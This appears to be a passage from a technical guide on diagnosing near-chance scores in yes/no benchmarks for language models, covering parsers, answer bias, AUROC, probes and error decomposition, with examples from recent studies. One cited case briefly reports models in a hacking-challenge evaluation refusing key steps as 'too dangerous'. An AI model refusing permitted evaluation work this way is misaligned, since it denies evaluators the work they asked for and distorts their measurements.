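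The forced answer can contradict the reasoning before it, so the evaluator should read a sample of replies and count how often the answer matches the written conclusion.

### Stable answers can still be wrong

An answer is stable if the model gives it again when the evaluator samples another reply, paraphrases the question or changes the format. It is best to report these three kinds of agreement separately, because an answer can be stable in one way but not another.

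If a model says yes to an item with probability p, two independent replies agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

They agree if both are yes, with probability p², or both are no, with probability (1 − p)². For p = 0.5 this is 50%, for p = 0.9 it is 82%, and for p = 0.99 it is 98%. To estimate it from m replies, k of which are yes, the evaluator counts the share of all pairs that agree:

[k(k − 1) + (m − k)(m − k − 1)] / [m(m − 1)]

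If a model answers yes in 8 of 10 runs of the same prompt, two different runs picked at random give the same answer with probability 58 / 90, or 64%. The average of this figure over all items measures how consistently the model answers when the prompt stays the same.

If a model answers yes with probability p in one format and q in another, the expected agreement between the two formats is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). For a model that answers yes 95% of the time in free text and 5% of the time in JSON, repeated answers agree 90.5% of the time within each format but only 9.5% of the time between them.

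Changes this large happen, at least on questions with no correct answer. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) asked models to name things such as a fruit or a tree. GPT-5.6 Terra answered "mango" in all 20 chat replies and "apple" in all 20 JSON replies. Claude Fable 5 answered "mango" 20 times in chat and 19 times in JSON. Among 144 cases in which a model had repeatedly given an unusual answer in chat, requesting JSON significantly changed the answers in 53%, which repeating the prompt in only one format would not have revealed.

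High agreement may also reflect bias. A model that answers each item at random, with a 90% chance of yes, will give the same answer in two runs on about 82% of items, because most answers in both runs are yes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement and would be about zero here. But a model that always answers yes gives the same answers across samples, paraphrases and formats, and still gets half of a balanced test wrong.

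Unstable answers can still contain useful information. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each item correctly. Two replies to the same item agree only 52% of the time, which looks almost random. But if the evaluator samples 11 replies per item and takes the majority answer, accuracy rises from 60% to about 75%.

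## Gathering direct evidence of weak reasoning

If a score stays near 50% after an evaluator has fixed the parser, refitted the threshold and tried several formats, weak reasoning is the most likely explanation. But that conclusion rests only on ruling out those other causes, and the model may instead have misunderstood the instructions. Stronger evidence would show that the model understands the task but can't do harder versions of it.

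| Evidence | What it makes unlikely |
|---|---|
| The model gets easy items right with the same prompt, answer words and parser | It misunderstood the task, or the parser misreads its replies |
| Accuracy on both yes items and no items falls as the items get harder | It just prefers one answer |
| Its written reasoning contains mistakes that lead to the wrong answer | The scorer lost a correct answer |
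| The score stays near 50% with room to reason and a refitted threshold | The format or threshold hid an ability |

### Changing only the difficulty

To measure the effect of difficulty, the evaluator keeps the prompt fixed and varies something like the number of premises. Here are two invented models, tested on equal numbers of yes items and no items at each level:

| Premises | Model J, yes items | Model J, no items | Model K, yes items | Model K, no items |
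|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | 95% | 97% | 95% |
| 5 | 78% | 74% | 98% | 54% |
| 8 | 53% | 49% | 100% | 2% |

Both models' accuracy falls from 96% to 76% to 51%. Model J gets worse at both kinds of item, as we would expect if it were becoming less able to follow the problem. Model K answers yes more and more often, and its logit margins may still separate the yes items from the no items at eight premises. The evaluator should therefore calculate AUROC as well as accuracy at each level.

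The test itself can also make accuracy fall when the model's reasoning hasn't changed. In a satisfiability problem, the model must decide whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause of a formula true. In 3-SAT, each clause has three parts, such as "A or not B or C". Random 3-SAT formulas switch from nearly always satisfiable to almost never satisfiable as the number of clauses per variable rises past about 4.26. A model that always answers "satisfiable" would therefore fall from nearly 100% accuracy to nearly 0% as the evaluator added clauses, without doing any reasoning.

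Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, found that models tend to call formulas satisfiable. They therefore built pairs of nearly identical formulas, one satisfiable and one not, and gave credit only when a model got both right. Balancing the answers within each level of difficulty prevents the same error in any yes/no test.

### RELIC: can this grammar generate this string?

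In *RELIC* (2026), Petty, Hu and colleagues gave eight models a grammar and a string of symbols, and asked them whether the grammar could generate the string. A grammar is a list of replacement rules. Suppose the rules are S → A B, A → C D, B → t66, C → t43 and D → t51. Starting from S, the rules give A B, then C D B, then t43 t51 t66. These rules generate no other string, so the answer is yes for "t43 t51 t66" and no for "t51 t43 t66".

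The real test used 200 random grammars, some with hundreds of rules, and strings of up to 50 symbols. The models could reason in writing as long as they ended with yes or no, so a lack of room to reason probably doesn't explain most of the failures. A standard algorithm solves every item in a number of steps proportional to the number of rules times the cube of the string's length, so the researchers knew in advance which items should be harder.

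The OpenAI models were tested in April and May 2025. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the results are more useful as an example of method than as a measure of current AI capabilities.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 70.4% | 0.70 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 63.4% | 0.58 |
| o4-mini | 59.2% | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 54.1% | 0.44 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.9% | 0.49 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 48.8% | 0.31 |
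| Gemma 3 4B | 48.7% | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 47.9% | 0.30 |

Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one calculated for yes and one for no. On balanced items, a model that says yes with probability b, whatever the item, has an expected macro F1 of about

½ × [b / (b + 0.5) + (1 − b) / (1.5 − b)]

Macro F1 is 0.50 for a coin flipper, 0.40 for a guesser who says yes 90% of the time, and 0.33 for a model that always gives the same answer. Accuracy is 50% in all three cases, so macro F1 adds information about bias.

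The three smallest models have macro F1 scores of 0.30 to 0.34, which suggests that they gave the same answer nearly every time. Unreadable replies may also have lowered the scores. The researchers capped replies at 2,048 tokens for DeepSeek-R1 7B and 4,096 for the Gemma models, which may have cut some off. To conclude that these three models reason poorly, an evaluator would also need their validity rates and the AUROC of their margins.

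### How accuracy falls in RELIC

The evidence of weak reasoning is much better for the stronger models. o3 and GPT-4.1 mini did well on small grammars, which shows that they understood the question and that the parser could read their answers. On grammars with about 500 rules that combine two parts, such as S → A B, every model was at or below chance. Accuracy also fell as strings got longer, most steeply somewhere between 5 and 15 symbols.

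In the researchers' regression, a tenfold increase in these rules lowers o3's accuracy by about 24 points but GPT-4.1 nano's by only about 2. A nearly flat line close to 50% is weak evidence about why a model fails, because a model that ignores the grammar would produce the same line.

The effect of string length is harder to interpret. GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini answered yes more often as strings got longer, and at 50 symbols nearly all their answers were yes. Like Model K, they may have kept some information that their answers didn't show. Petty and colleagues did not measure AUROC, so we can't tell from their results.

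In their regression, raw accuracy rises with string length for five of the eight models, although balanced accuracy falls. This is probably because the test doesn't have equal numbers of yes and no strings at each length, so a preference for one answer can raise or lower raw accuracy as the strings get longer.

The models mostly agreed on which items were hard, even among grammars or strings of similar size. Some items may be harder than their size suggests, but models that prefer the same answer will also make the same mistakes. GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini, the two that leaned towards yes, agreed with each other much more than with the rest.

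### From applying rules to guessing

Written reasoning can show where a model goes wrong. On a five-symbol string, GPT-4.1 mini tried the possible ways of splitting the string, found the rules that produced each part and correctly answered yes. DeepSeek-R1 7B, given a longer string, checked whether it contained the symbol t27. That symbol wasn't in the string or the grammar, so its absence proved nothing. The model answered no, which happened to be correct. An evaluator who reads only the replies with wrong answers would miss this kind of failure.

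To measure the change in approach, the researchers had GPT-5 sort replies from the three GPT-4.1 models into categories. A rule-based reply had to contain a full derivation or a proof that none exists, while a heuristic one could be an argument that a long string is probably valid. The share of rule-based replies peaked at short lengths, then fell quickly as the models turned to guessing.

GPT-5 agreed with the majority of human readers on 83% of 62 sample replies. That agreement is high enough to detect a large shift but too low to trust the exact percentages. GPT-5 also didn't check every step, so some replies in the rule-based group probably contain errors.

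The models' token use also peaked on strings of roughly 4 to 12 symbols, depending on the model, and then declined, even though the standard algorithm needs far more steps for longer strings. At the peak they used only about a tenth of the available tokens, so replies cut off at the limit can't explain most of the decline in the OpenAI models.

Petty and colleagues call this "quiet quitting" and conclude that o3 and o4-mini must have started guessing too, although the reasoning of those two models is hidden. "Must" is too strong, because a short reply can also be valid. For example, a model can quickly reject even a very long string if no derivation can end in the string's last symbol. But accuracy fell along with token use, so guessing is a sensible explanation.

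### Why training on labels is a limited test

Petty and colleagues considered whether the small models had failed to understand the task. They trained Gemma 3 1B and 4B on examples from 100 grammars, where each example was the usual prompt followed by the correct answer. Accuracy on held-out examples did not improve significantly over five training runs per model. The researchers took this as evidence that misunderstanding the task was not the main problem.

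The result is evidence against a simple bias or formatting problem, since training on correct answers should teach a model to give a readable answer and to use any information it already has. But it is weak evidence about whether the models could reason in writing. The training examples contained no derivations, so the models learned to answer immediately, and theoretical results suggest that models of this type can't solve the task in general without intermediate steps. A model that could learn to reason through these problems might therefore still fail this test.

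Training the model on worked derivations would be more informative, as the researchers suggest. If accuracy then rose on new grammars, the evaluator would know that the model can learn the method, but not whether it could use it before the training.

Petty and colleagues also compared RELIC with other benchmarks, including IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions. Models that handled longer strings on RELIC generally scored higher on the others too. The researchers see this as evidence that RELIC measures more than a model's ability to understand the task's format.

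A correlation between RELIC and IFEval scores can't show that weak reasoning causes low RELIC scores, because models that misread RELIC's instructions would probably do badly on IFEval too. A model with a high IFEval score and a low RELIC score would be better evidence. The comparison also covers only eight models, and stronger models tend to do better on most benchmarks.

### Evidence from newer models

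A test without yes/no answers avoids most of the problem with bias. In *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) gave models a grammar for two invented languages and asked them to translate sentences from one into the other. Guessing almost never produces the exact translation, so the chance level is close to zero.

GPT-5 was nearly perfect on the smallest grammars and shortest sentences, but its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew towards 10,000 rules. The models' most common errors were choosing the wrong word from the target language, inventing a word and leaving a word untranslated. They had little trouble with word order, which suggests that they were worse at finding the right entries in a long list than at applying the grammar.

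The satisfiability study by Zhang and colleagues includes a good easy control, 2-SAT. Each clause in 2-SAT has two parts instead of three, which makes the problem much easier for an algorithm. GPT-5 and several other reasoning models distinguished the paired 2-SAT formulas very well, even with more than 50 variables. On 3-SAT, the 12 models in the study had very limited ability with more than 25 variables, and GPT-5 also got worse as the number grew. Because the two problems use almost the same notation, misunderstanding it can't explain the difference.

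The researchers also asked models for variable values that make a satisfiable formula true, which a program can check. A model that correctly guesses "satisfiable" earns no credit on this check unless it supplies such values. Many yes/no tests could similarly ask for a counterexample, a derivation or other evidence that is easy to verify.

Another of their checks is less convincing. They rewrote the formulas as problems about graphs and about packing boxes, and found that most models' verdicts stayed the same on more than 80% of the items. They interpret this as evidence of a stable decision rule, but a model that always answers "satisfiable" would also give the same verdict on every version of an item.

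*SATBench* (2025) shows how easily bias and difficulty can be confused. On its hard puzzles, models averaged 67.3% on satisfiable items and 39.3% on unsatisfiable ones. The paper attributes this gap to the fact that proving a puzzle satisfiable takes only one solution, while proving it unsatisfiable requires ruling out every possibility. That's true, but a preference for answering "satisfiable" would produce the same gap.

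### What a probe can prove

Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that usually takes a weighted sum of a model's internal activations, to predict a property such as the correct answer. If the probe works on new items, the activations contain information about that property in an easily extracted form. This doesn't show that the model uses the information when it answers, or that reasoning produced it.

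In the November 2026 study of German texts described earlier, Laubrock also used probes to test whether the six models had the information needed to tell human from AI writing. The models had 4 to 12 billion parameters. Laubrock tested each one as a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and after post-training, which turns it into an assistant. The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries.

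Because many models gave the same answer to almost every text, Laubrock calculated d′ from the AUROC of their margins. A negative value means that human texts tended to get higher scores for "AI" than AI texts did. The table gives medians across the models:

| Texts | Probes | Classifier using word frequencies | Answers, base models | Answers, post-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.4 | 1.7 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
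| Newspaper segments | 2.7 | Near maximum | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.7 | Near maximum | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The probes separated the texts well, but the answers barely separated them and were often inverted. After post-training, Qwen3 8B had a d′ of −1.01 on the newspaper segments, so the AI text got the higher score for "AI" in only about 24% of pairs, and changing the threshold could not correct this ordering.

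With the same prompt before and after post-training, d′ fell by 0.34 on average (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56), and it fell in 14 of 18 combinations of model and text type. Across three wordings of the prompt, the average fall was 0.29. Post-training seems to make these judgments worse on average, but the effect is modest and varies a lot, and six model families are a small sample.

### Three controls for a probe

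A successful probe may only be detecting which words appear in the text. An evaluator can check this by training a classifier on word counts and comparing its performance with the probe's. In Laubrock's study, the word-frequency classifier did as well as the probes or better. Even a probe on the average of the words' input vectors, before any processing by the network, reached a d′ of about 1.5 on the chats. So the models had the information, but the probe results are no evidence that the models had worked out who wrote the texts.

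The second control is to shuffle the labels. With thousands of activations and only 103 newspaper texts, a probe can fit even random labels perfectly on its training items. On held-out items, such a probe should have an AUROC of 0.5. A clearly higher result would mean that information has leaked between the training and test items. Laubrock's shuffled probes averaged 0.50.

The third control is to hold out whole groups of items. Laubrock kept all texts based on the same human original together, so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognising the topic. A stricter version trains the probe on one kind of text and tests it on another. When Laubrock trained probes on newspaper segments and tested them on chats, the probes for the two Gemma 3 models and Qwen3 8B tended to rate human chats as more AI-like than AI chats, with a d′ of about −0.5. The features that mark AI writing in newspaper articles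 can therefore mark human writing in chats. If Laubrock had tested these probes only on newspaper texts, they would have looked like general detectors of AI writing.

Probes can also pass such controls. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes on four models to predict what a user's request requires, such as looking something up or changing a record. They then wrote 220 requests with misleading words. One mentions a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests a search of live data, but the request already contains the number the user wants. The probes beat the best text-based classifier by about 20 to 24 points on these requests, so the activations contained more than the words themselves.

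The models did much worse than the probes at classifying ordinary requests when they had to answer in words. Choo and colleagues describe this as information that the models hold but don't reliably express. But the comparison favours the probes, which learned the categories from 1,600 labelled requests, while the models had four worked examples. Part of the gap may come from the models having too little information about what the categories mean.

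### Negated statements

Laubrock found the opposite effect of post-training on statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The test had 748 pairs, each with one true and one false statement. In every base model, the probes reached a d′ of 4.54, the highest that a test of this size can measure.

| Model | Answers, base model | Answers, post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
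| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 3.80 |

Post-training greatly improved the answers of four models. The other two were already perfect, and one of them got slightly worse. (The results for the Gemma base models are less certain, because they gave the two answer words at most about a third of their probability.)

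Laubrock concludes that the base models had combined the fact with the negation but failed to use the result, but the probes' perfect accuracy doesn't prove this. Every statement in the set contains "not", so a statement is true exactly when the city and country don't belong together. A probe could get every item right by detecting whether the two match and learning to reverse the answer, in which case the probe would supply the negation, not the model.

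Another of Laubrock's tests supports this reading. Probes trained on statements without "not" gave mostly reversed results on negated statements in the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus (d′ of −1.28 and −1.43). After the first stage of post-training, d′ rose to +0.69 and +3.05. To show that a model handles negation, an evaluator should train the probe on plain statements and test it on negated ones, or train it on both.

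### Testing whether the model can use the information

To show that a model uses a piece of information, researchers must change something inside the model and check whether its answer changes. In activation patching, they copy activations from one version of a model into another while it processes the same prompt. Laubrock copied only the activations at the words of the negated statement from the post-trained OLMo 2 into the base version. At one layer, this produced 82% of the improvement from post-training. In Apertus, the same patch produced at most 23%, and most of the improvement came from activations at later positions, where the model prepares its answer. Post-training had therefore changed how OLMo 2 represented the statement, as well as how it answered.

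Training can also test whether a model can use information that a probe finds. Laubrock trained the base version of OLMo 2 on a general set of conversations plus about 2,000 news texts correctly labelled as human or AI. The model's d′ rose to 2.18 on the newspaper segments and 1.39 on the textbook summaries, while training with random labels left both near zero. With the correct labels, d′ on the chats fell to −0.58, as one would expect if the model had learned the features of AI-written news.

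Training on labels alone worked here but failed in RELIC. The model could pick up a text's style just by reading it, so it only needed to learn which features go with which answer. RELIC's grammar problems require a long series of steps, which the model doesn't learn from labels.

A failed probe doesn't prove that a model's reasoning is weak. The information may be present in a form that a simple classifier can't read, or it may not exist until the model has written out its reasoning. If a model can reason before answering, the evaluator should take the activations after the reasoning and just before the answer, then check whether the probe succeeds on easy items. If the probe works on easy items but fails on hard ones, and the model's own accuracy falls similarly, that is much better evidence of weak reasoning than a single failed probe at the end of the question.

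## Combining the checks and reporting the diagnosis

A fault in one part of a test can look like a fault in another, and running the checks in a fixed order makes an evaluator less likely to blame the wrong part.

### The order of the checks

1. Read a sample of raw outputs, including some that the scorer marked correct.
2. Count the unreadable outputs in each answer class and sort them by cause.
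3. Compare accuracy on yes items with accuracy on no items.
4. Read the probabilities of yes and no, where available, and calculate AUROC.
5. Change the format and the wording of the question.
6. Test the reasoning with easier items and, for open models, probes.

Each check relies on the ones before it. For instance, accuracy on yes items means little if the parser reads some yeses as noes. The order also saves money, because the first four checks need only stored replies and probabilities, while the last two need new runs.

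*AMEL* (2026) tests whether earlier messages in a conversation influence a model's yes/no judgments. The first version of its parser had a fault of this kind. It recognised "no" more readily than "yes", which inflated the share of noes in the baseline and made the effect of earlier messages look smaller than it was.

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and other organisations recommend fixing problems with the set-up first, because they distort the measurement of ability (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*). In one of their examples, models did unexpectedly badly on hacking challenges. Reading some of the low-scoring attempts showed that models had refused to take key steps, calling them "too dangerous". A keyword search missed many of these refusals because the models worded them in so many ways.

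It is best to record which replies are readable before scoring them. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, gave maths problems to three Qwen and two DeepSeek models with a limit of 2,048 tokens. The Qwen models ran out of tokens without an answer on 49 of 450 attempts, and the DeepSeek models on 5 of 300. An automatic scorer put DeepSeek 7.9 points behind Qwen. After a panel of language models rechecked suspected scoring errors, DeepSeek was 6.9 points ahead. But the panel reviewed 70 of DeepSeek's 75 failed attempts and only 24 of Qwen's 77, so the reversal partly reflects which replies were rechecked. Any recheck should use the same selection rule for every model.

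After changing the format, the evaluator has to repeat the earlier checks. In *RAMP* (2026), a test with yes/no questions about images, switching from a bare answer to a structured one lowered the AUROC of a small model, SmolVLM-256M, from 0.70 to 0.61. (This AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.)

Repeatedly adjusting the set-up can fit it to the particular items tested. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), written by an international network of government AI institutes, recommends adjusting prompts and settings on 70–80% of the items and using the rest only for the final result. With 1,000 items, that leaves 200 to 300 for the final score and a margin of roughly 6 to 7 points either side of 50%, which is too wide to distinguish most near-chance scores from chance. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb. For near-chance scores, it makes more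 sense to tune on 200 or 300 items and keep the rest for the final score.

### Patterns and their likely causes

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Many unreadable replies that contain a clear answer | Parser | Fix the parser and rescore |
| Many unreadable replies without an answer | Token limit, refusals or unclear instructions | Change the setting or prompt and rerun |
| Almost always the same answer, AUROC well above 0.5 | Misplaced threshold | Fit a threshold on separate items |
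| Almost always the same answer, AUROC near 0.5 | Bias with little information behind it | Let the model reason in writing |
| Almost always the same answer, no probabilities | Unclear: misplaced threshold or no information | Sample repeatedly, or add balanced worked examples |
| No bias on a reversal test, score near 50% | Unclear: no bias, or biases that cancel | Replace yes and no with letters |
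| Near chance in one word, much better in free text | No room to reason, or a faulty constraint | Compare one-word answers with and without blocking |
| Good on easy items, near chance on hard ones, in both classes | Weak reasoning on hard items | Read the written reasoning |
| Near chance on easy and hard items in every format | Unclear: wrong labels, misunderstood task or weak reasoning | Check labels by hand and explain the task differently |
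| Near-chance answers, successful probe | Unclear: unused information or a surface cue | Compare the probe with a word-count classifier |
| AUROC well below 0.5 | Swapped labels, or a question with two readings | Check the labels and reword the question |

A failed probe can also be inconclusive. Jang and colleagues point out that the required answer format may disrupt the activations the probe uses, even if the model has judged the item correctly.

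One reply can fit several causes of failure, since a truncated reply usually has no answer either. *ArgGYM* (2026), a test of reasoning in which new arguments can overturn a conclusion, therefore checks each failure for truncation, a missing answer, a wrong layout and unreadable lines, in that order, and counts it as a wrong judgment only if none of these applies. On one task, 1,219 of 1,491 failures were wrong judgments. But in *PetriBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about systems that change state, most of DeepSeek V4 Flash's failures had no readable final answer.

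### A model with several faults

Here are the results of an invented model on 1,000 balanced items:

| | Answers yes | Answers no | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes items | 360 | 40 | 100 |
| No items | 280 | 120 | 100 |

The model gets 480 items right, a headline accuracy of 48%, with a 95% interval from 44.9% to 51.1%. This is higher than the roughly 40% that a guesser with the same number of unreadable replies would score, although it looks like guessing because the interval includes 50%.

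Of the 800 readable answers, 60% are correct. The hit rate is 0.90 and the false-alarm rate is 0.70, which gives a d′ of about 0.76 and a criterion of −0.90. The model has some ability to tell the items apart but is biased toward answering yes. With an unbiased threshold, its accuracy would be about 65%.

| | Accuracy | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| As scored | 48% | |
| With every reply readable | 60% | 12 points |
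| With an unbiased threshold as well | 65% | 5 points |
| With no errors | 100% | 35 points |

Unreadable replies therefore account for 12 of the 52 missing points and bias accounts for 5 (95% interval about 3 to 6), leaving 35.

The main assumption in this calculation is that the unreadable items resemble the readable ones. The validity rate is 80% in both classes, which is reassuring, but the unreadable items might still be harder. If the model would only have guessed on them, its accuracy with every reply readable would be 58%, and the loss would be 10 points instead of 12. Without any assumption about the unreadable items, that accuracy could be anywhere from 48% to 68%, and the loss anywhere from 0 to 20 points.

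The 65% also depends on the equal-spread model behind d′, which predicts an AUROC of Φ(d′/√2), or about 0.70. If the measured AUROC is far from 0.70, the evaluator should replace the 65% with the accuracy of a threshold fitted on other items.

### Why the shares depend on the order

Suppose the evaluator corrects the bias first and still counts unreadable replies as wrong. Accuracy rises from 48% to 0.8 × 65%, or about 52%, so bias now accounts for 4 points. Making the replies readable then adds 13 points.

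The change is larger if we first assume the model makes no mistakes on readable items. It would then score 80%, with no bias left to correct, and the unreadable replies would account for the remaining 20 points.

| Order of correction | Unreadable replies | Bias | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable replies, bias, other errors | 12 | 5 | 35 |
| Bias, unreadable replies, other errors | 13 | 4 | 35 |
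| Other errors before the rest | 20 | 0 | 32 |
| Average over all six orders | 16 | 2 | 34 |

Banks have the same problem when they explain why two forecasts differ. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) notes that the shares add up exactly in any order, but each input's share can change a lot with the order. A standard remedy is the Shapley value, which averages each share over all orders, as in the last row. *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions* (2023) notes that theory gives no reason to prefer any one order.

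The 12, 5 and 35 points are more useful here than the average, as long as the report states their order, because they follow the order in which repairs are possible. An evaluator can repair the parser and then the threshold, but can't give the model perfect reasoning and see what remains.

### What the remaining 35 points may contain

Some of the 35 lost points may come from the test itself, for example from wrong labels, so it would be a mistake to attribute them all to weak reasoning.

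*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) describes a similar defect in a test of twelve models in eleven languages. Two translations omitted an essential clause, so the models solved a different problem from the one in the answer key. The language model that sorted the errors classified the mismatch as a reasoning failure.

The model may also lack a fact. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test on Australian clinical policy, asks each question with and without the relevant rule in the prompt. If a model answers a question correctly only with the rule, the benchmark counts a recall failure. If it answers incorrectly both times, the benchmark counts a reasoning failure. This is a good design, but on a yes/no test random guessing would produce each of these patterns on about 25% of the items. The evaluator should therefore also count the items that the model gets right only without the rule,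 and use McNemar's test to check whether the rule helps.

Testing the steps of a task separately can narrow the diagnosis further. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) tests whether models recognise an emotion in a recording, whether they can judge replies once told the emotion, and whether they can do both together. Gemini-3-Pro failed the combined task in 26% of the cases where it had passed both parts, so its difficulty in those cases was in combining the steps.

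### A published decomposition of speech models

*Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (Peng and Nuchged, August 2026) presents a decomposition based on measurements at several points inside a model. The paper tested five models on acted speech from two datasets, CREMA-D and VESUS. The models had to classify the speaker as happy, sad, angry or neutral by answering A, B, C or D, so chance is about 25%.

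The researchers measured the accuracy of the answer the model wrote, the option with the highest logit, a fitted rule that could reweight and shift the option logits, and a probe on the full internal activations, all at the same answer token. The differences between successive accuracies are, in order, the endpoint gap, the decision-rule gap and the readout-coverage gap. In a yes/no test, the fitted rule would be a threshold on the logit margin, with the direction reversed if necessary.

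The endpoint gap was practically zero in all ten combinations of model and dataset, because the models always wrote a permitted answer and it matched the highest logit. The written answers averaged 47.4% and the probes 75.2%. Of the 27.8 points between them, 9.7 were lost at the decision rule and 18.1 at the readout. Here are five of the combinations:

| Model and dataset | Written answer | Fitted rule | Probe | Decision-rule gap | Readout gap |
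|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, CREMA-D | 70.3% | 90.0% | 95.9% | 19.7 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, CREMA-D | 52.7% | 73.3% | 87.1% | 20.7 | 13.8 |
| Kimi-Audio, CREMA-D | 39.9% | 58.5% | 85.7% | 18.6 | 27.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio, VESUS | 36.8% | 43.6% | 60.3% | 6.8 | 16.7 |
| Phi-4-MM, CREMA-D | 27.9% | 35.4% | 72.2% | 7.5 | 36.8 |

(The gaps are in percentage points, calculated before rounding.)

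The decision-rule gap was larger in four combinations and the readout gap in six. For Qwen2-Audio, the decision-rule gap was larger on CREMA-D and the readout gap was larger on VESUS, so a diagnosis from one dataset may not hold on another.

Phi-4-MM scored 27.9%, close to chance, and the best rule the researchers could fit to its option logits reached only 35.4%. So correcting its bias would achieve little, even though the probe identified the emotion 72.2% of the time.

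To test whether bias explained the decision-rule gap, Peng and Nuchged applied the batch-average correction of Zhou and colleagues to the option logits. The models then generated their answers as usual. Accuracy rose in all ten combinations, by 1.0 to 13.9 points, or 27% to 87% of the gap. A constant preference for certain options therefore explains only part of the gap.

The readout gap is harder to interpret because the probe had far more inputs than the fitted rule, which used only three differences between logits. A more flexible classifier on those three differences didn't close the gap, so the rule's simplicity isn't the main reason for the gap.

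The researchers also tested whether the models used the extra information. They took the activations that best revealed the emotion outside the option logits and replaced them with those from a recording of the same speaker saying the same words with a different emotion. The answers changed at most 2.1 percentage points more often than after a random replacement of the same kind. The models apparently made little use of this information, so they couldn't match the probe's accuracy with a better threshold.

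### What to report

Another evaluator should be able to recalculate the result and reach a different diagnosis if the evidence supports one. For the invented model, a short report could contain the following:

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Counts | The full table of yes, no and unreadable replies for each class |
| Validity | 80% on yes items and 80% on no items, with causes |
| Prompt | Full text, including worked examples and the order of the answer words |
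| Parser | The exact rules and the results of a manual check |
| Decoding | Model version, provider, temperature, reasoning setting, token limit, blocked tokens and number of runs |
| Results | Valid-only accuracy 60% (57% to 63%), d′ 0.76 (0.55 to 0.97), c −0.90 (−1.01 to −0.80) |
| Adjustments | Everything the evaluator changed, and which items they used to choose the changes |

The report should state the denominator of every accuracy. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026), for instance, defines accuracy as the share of valid predictions that are correct, so its figures aren't comparable with headline accuracy. If groups of items have different weights, the report should give those too. Hasan and colleagues found that weighting their four groups equally moved strong models' accuracy closer to 50%, by as much as about 9 points, and they published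 accuracy under five weightings.

*M-GATE* (2026), which asks models whether sentences contain grammatical errors, describes its yes/no parser unusually well. If a reply doesn't begin with yes or no, the parser passes it to Claude Haiku 4.5, which happened for fewer than 2% of replies. The researchers read about 50 of those replies per language and found no errors. The one weakness is that they manually checked only replies passed to Haiku. Empty replies, under 0.03% of the total, count as wrong.

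When unreadable replies are more common, the report should show how much they could change the conclusion. In *AMEL*, 7.09% of replies were unreadable. The standardised effect was −0.17 without them, but would shrink to −0.025 if all of them had counted against it.

The wording of the claim matters as much as the numbers. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models to match texts to their writers' ages, and Grok 4.5 did no better than chance (p = 0.76). The paper describes this as performance equivalent to guessing on the task, but says it isn't evidence that the model guesses at random. That caution is sensible, though calling the performance "equivalent" would need an equivalence test. Another model's average was also not significantly below chance, but it got every match wrong in 24 of 42 sessions. Guessing would rarely produce that many, and would be expected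 to produce 14.

The invented model's result could be reported this way: "When asked for a one-word answer, the model scored 48% on 1,000 balanced items, with 200 unreadable replies counted as wrong. It got 60% of the readable items right and said yes too often. Correcting that bias would raise its accuracy on readable items to an estimated 65%. The test did not measure how well the model does when it can reason in writing." Saying that the model "performs at chance" would be false, and saying that it "cannot reason" would go far beyond the evidence.
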